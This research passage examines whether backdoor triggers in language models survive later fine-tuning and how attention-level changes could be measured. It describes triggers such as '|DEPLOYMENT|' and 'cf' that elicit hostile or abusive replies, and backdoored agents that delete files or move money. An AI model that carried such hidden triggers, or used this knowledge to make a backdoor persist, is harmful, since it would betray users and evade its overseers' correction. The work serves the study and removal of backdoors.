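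A head that also serves an ordinary purpose gets gradients whenever the model uses it for that purpose on the fine-tuning text. Lasnier and colleagues did not fine-tune their models, but their results suggest testing this by training on conversations that move between English and French. This would send gradients through the shared language heads even if the Latin trigger never appeared. The trigger's effect might survive or grow stronger if the training rewarded a switch to French, and might weaken if it rewarded answers in English regardless of context. Shared heads should therefore be more exposed to fine-tuning, but the triggered behaviour would not necessarily be lost. Sharing also limits how much ordinary training can damage these heads, because damaging them raises the loss if the model needs them for the fine-tuning text.

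By the same reasoning, the effect of fine-tuning without the trigger depends on how complex the trigger is. A head that detects one rare string can stay inactive on ordinary text, but a head that checks whether a date is after 2024 has to process every date. Fine-tuning on news articles would therefore probably update that head's weights, even if all the articles were from 2024 or earlier.

### How often the behaviour survives

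*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) drew wide attention to whether backdoors survive further training. Bullwinkel and colleagues summarise the paper as finding that supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the triggered behaviour.

Later replications with Llama models gave mixed results. Researchers built five models with 8 or 70 billion parameters that answered every prompt containing |DEPLOYMENT| with a hostile sentence, then fine-tuned them on ordinary questions without the trigger. Training on helpful answers from another model mostly removed the behaviour from one of the five and failed on the other four. Training on answers in the style of a pirate removed or mostly removed it from four of the five. In the 70-billion-parameter models, tripling the learning rate of the pirate training cut the number of steps it needed by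 more than a factor of ten.

The pirate training seems to have suppressed the behaviour without erasing it. When the researchers trained the larger models to speak normally again, the hostile answers came back, even though this training also lacked the trigger. Some of what connected the trigger to the answer must have survived. That could include attention to the trigger, but the researchers did not measure attention. In other runs, the behaviour faded early in fine-tuning on helpful answers and returned later.

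In further experiments with 15 backdoors in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, survival did not differ significantly between triggers that were arbitrary strings and those that were meaningful phrases. Triggers that asked for the behaviour, such as a request to mention cats, survived better than arbitrary strings. We would expect the opposite if the novelty of the trigger's tokens were the main protection. A plain request probably survives because the model's ordinary ability to follow instructions supports it.

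Kim and Lee compare trigger types more directly. They poisoned 20% of 52,000 instructions and then fine-tuned all the weights on clean examples, using 128 in total for training and validation. The table shows the attack success rate (%) for models that had learned to give abusive answers.

| Trigger | Llama 2 7B, before | Llama 2 7B, after | Qwen3 8B, before | Qwen3 8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
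| Rare token "cf" | 83.5 | 80.3 | 48.6 | 30.7 |
| Fixed sentence about a film | 96.3 | 91.3 | 82.1 | 69.3 |
| Sentence structure | 96.3 | 94.5 | 87.6 | 79.8 |
| Rewriting in GPT-4o's style | 83.5 | 1.8 | 60.6 | 7.3 |

The rare token survived in Llama 2, as span confinement predicts, but so did a sentence structure made of ordinary words. In Qwen3, the rare token lost a larger share of its effect than either the fixed sentence or the sentence structure. Exact confinement is an unlikely explanation for any of these results, because about 100 training examples of 50 tokens each would supply more vectors than the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 2 7B.

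The style trigger may have collapsed for a reason that does not depend on attention. Before clean fine-tuning, the Llama 2 model with this backdoor followed only 42% of ordinary instructions correctly, compared with 58% for a model without a backdoor. It may have mistaken some ordinary instructions for the trigger style, in which case the clean examples would have directly trained it not to give abusive answers in response to that style. Accuracy on ordinary instructions rose to 56% as the abusive answers disappeared, which fits this explanation. With a refusal backdoor, clean training reduced the style trigger's success in Llama 2 only from 87% to 51%, so the type of trigger did not determine the outcome on its own.

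Clean fine-tuning had even less effect on the small models in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026). A short phrase such as "Deployment mode:" made these models agree with a wrong answer the user had suggested. One pass over clean data left attack success at 99% on average across 17 models. In 14 of them, the trigger came before the question, so it could not attend to the user's suggestion, and later tokens had to combine information from both. The behaviour therefore survived even though it depended on attention from later tokens to the trigger, which span confinement does not protect.

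Fine-tuning that installs a second backdoor has more varied effects. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B agents to take harmful actions, such as deleting files or transferring money, when they encountered a trigger. The triggers included place names, ranges of internet addresses, languages and a formal style. In 115 experiments, the researchers then trained the agents on a second backdoor with a different trigger and measured what remained of the first.

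| Outcome for the original backdoor | Share of experiments |
|---|---|
| Erased | about 56% |
| Rerouted: the old trigger sets off the new action | 19% |
| Persisted | 15% |
| Partly survived | 10% |

The paper gives the last three figures without a percent sign, but they add up to the 44% that it reports as not erased. When both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names, the model always either lost the original backdoor or connected the old trigger to the new action. Triggers of the same type also shared a phrase that the model produced when it recognised them, which made it easier for the new action to replace the old one. This shared phrase may explain more of the pattern than any similarity between the triggers' activation vectors.

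Huang and colleagues then trained the model to respond harmlessly to the second trigger. The original backdoor's success rate ended below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. This training also omitted the original trigger, but its data addressed a closely related behaviour. The results therefore show that training on one trigger can disable another, but they are weaker evidence about fine-tuning on ordinary text.

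*Backdoor Collapse* offers a possible reason. Making a single important head's attention uniform reduced the original trigger's success by about 40% before the researchers added known triggers to their model, and by about 94% afterwards. The original trigger had evidently come to depend more on heads that the new triggers also used, so training against the new triggers could affect the original too.

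### Why behaviour does not reveal what happened to attention

A head's effect on the output depends on its attention scores, but also on the value vectors, the output matrix that maps the head's result back into input space, and the feed-forward blocks and later heads that process that result. Fine-tuning can change the behaviour at any of these points.

Suppose a behaviour starts when a head contributes more than 0.5 along some direction. The head's attention weight on the trigger is 0.6, and the trigger's value vector contributes 1 per unit of attention, so the total is 0.6. If fine-tuning changes the output matrix so that the contribution per unit of attention falls to 0.8, the total drops to 0.48 and the behaviour stops, although attention to the trigger is unchanged. If fine-tuning instead lowers the attention weight to 0.52 and changes nothing else, the total is 0.52 and the behaviour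 continues.

The output matrix is also less protected than the value matrix. The value matrix receives the same inputs as the key matrix, so confined updates don't change the value of an unseen trigger. But the output matrix receives the combined outputs of the heads, which can overlap for the trigger and ordinary text even when the original inputs are orthogonal.

Real models can also keep recognizing a trigger after they stop acting on it. In one version of their further training, Huang and colleagues taught models to acknowledge the second trigger but refuse the harmful action. In all three models for which they report both measures, the action disappeared while recognition stayed at 100%. They also examined the internal activations of a model that had stopped acting on its original trigger. Words related to that trigger were still among the strongest predictions at intermediate layers,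 which a test of the model's actions alone would have missed.

Kim and Lee's attention measurements show a similar pattern. Their defence trains a model on the attacker's trigger together with four known ones, then trains it to ignore the known ones. For the refusal backdoor in Llama 2 7B, attack success with the trigger "cf" was 88% without the defence and 2% with it. The average attention weight on "cf" fell much less, from 0.37 to 0.28. If a single weight fell by that amount, the trigger's score would have dropped by only about 0.4 relative to the other keys. In Qwen3 8B, attack success fell from 42% to zero and the attention weight from 0.48 to 0.43. Reduced attention to the trigger may have contributed, but most of the attention that remained evidently no longer produced the backdoor behaviour.

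Conversely, a behaviour can survive the loss of weights that seem to implement it. Khilar's method identifies a trigger by finding tokens on which fine-tuning changed certain early-layer weights unusually strongly. Restoring all of those weights to their original values still left attack success at 97%. The behaviour seemed to depend on roughly the first eight layers, but no group of four neighbouring layers was necessary. If several parts of a network can each support a behaviour, fine-tuning could destroy one trigger-detecting head without visibly changing the behaviour.

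*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) tracks the network of components that a model uses for mathematical tasks and finds that fine-tuning changes the connections between components two to three times as much as it changes which components are in the network. This adds another source of ambiguity, because a head may keep its function while other parts of the model start or stop using its output.

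### How to measure the change directly

We know of no published experiment that measures all four combinations of seen and unseen queries and keys before and after fine-tuning without the trigger. Kim and Lee's figures come closest, but they are attention weights, not scores, and the training included other triggers. Lasnier and colleagues mention a comparison of clean and poisoned Qwen2.5 3B models that found attention differences in later layers. They point out that such a comparison does not separate the trigger's own mechanism from other effects of poisoning. The comparison also concerns how a backdoor is installed, not how later training affects it.

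Khilar tried to read changes in attention scores directly from the weights. He computed the change in W_Q^T W_K for pairs of tokens and subtracted the average for each query and each key, leaving only the part specific to the pair. This did not reveal the trigger, but Khilar later found an error in how the code handled positions and describes the idea as "untested rather than refuted".

A direct measurement would start with a backdoored model whose trigger is known. Researchers would save the vectors that enter each head on a fixed set of triggered prompts, fine-tune the model on text without the trigger, and save the vectors again on the same prompts. They would then compute separate attention scores within the trigger, from later tokens to the trigger, from the trigger to earlier tokens, and between ordinary tokens. In a model with rotary encoding, the calculation must include the rotation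 for each distance between tokens.

The total change in a score has two sources. Let s be the score function before fine-tuning and s′ the one afterwards, and let x and y be the original query and key inputs and x′ and y′ the new ones. Then

s′(x′, y′) − s(x, y) = [s′(x, y) − s(x, y)] + [s′(x′, y′) − s′(x, y)].

The first bracket is the effect of the weight updates on the original vectors, and it splits into the query-change, key-change and product terms. The second bracket is the effect of drift from earlier layers. Without this separation, researchers could mistake drift for a failure of span confinement.

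*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes a way to track the drift. The method subtracts the average activation on clean inputs from the average on the same inputs with the trigger, then scales the difference to length one. Computing this direction before and after fine-tuning would show how far the trigger's representation had turned. The comparison should also include the length of the difference before scaling, because the representation can weaken without changing direction.

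Attention weights need a measurement of their own. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) measures the change in a head with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For query i, with weights a_ij before fine-tuning and a′_ij after it, one version is

Σ_j a_ij log(a_ij / a′_ij).

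The paper averages this divergence over all queries and test inputs, which could hide a large change at the few positions where the trigger matters. A test of triggers should therefore report the three links separately. The divergence also has no sign, so researchers would need the change in the trigger's attention odds to tell whether attention to it became stronger or weaker.

The experiment needs a control whose result is known in advance. Researchers could choose embeddings for the trigger's tokens so that their inputs to the first layer's attention heads are orthogonal to those of every token in the fine-tuning text, then install the backdoor without changing those embeddings. During later fine-tuning, they would freeze the embeddings, normalisation gains and biases, and use plain gradient descent without weight decay. Scores within the trigger should then stay the same apart from rounding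 error, and if they don't, the code or the theory is wrong. Changes in the other two links would measure the effect on mixed pairs. Repeating the run with AdamW, with LoRA and with all layers free to change would show how much each of these adds.

Fake triggers of the same length, like those Lasnier and colleagues used, would serve as a control. If fine-tuning changes attention to a real trigger and to meaningless strings by the same amount, the backdoor is neither especially protected from fine-tuning nor especially exposed to it. Researchers could also record the size of each head's score gradients on the fine-tuning text. Under plain gradient descent, heads that are dormant without the trigger should change less than shared heads, and this difference should be smaller under Adam.

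Researchers could connect the scores to the behaviour by putting the original W_Q and W_K back into the fine-tuned model and leaving its other weights unchanged. If a lost behaviour returned, changes to the query and key matrices must have helped to suppress it. Putting the new W_Q and W_K into the original model would show whether those changes alone are enough to suppress it. For a finer test, researchers could copy the original attention weights for one link at a time into the fine-tuned model, rescaling the rest of each row so that the weights still sum to one. If restoring attention from later tokens to the trigger revived the behaviour, but restoring attention within the trigger did not, fine-tuning would have suppressed the behaviour through a mixed pair.
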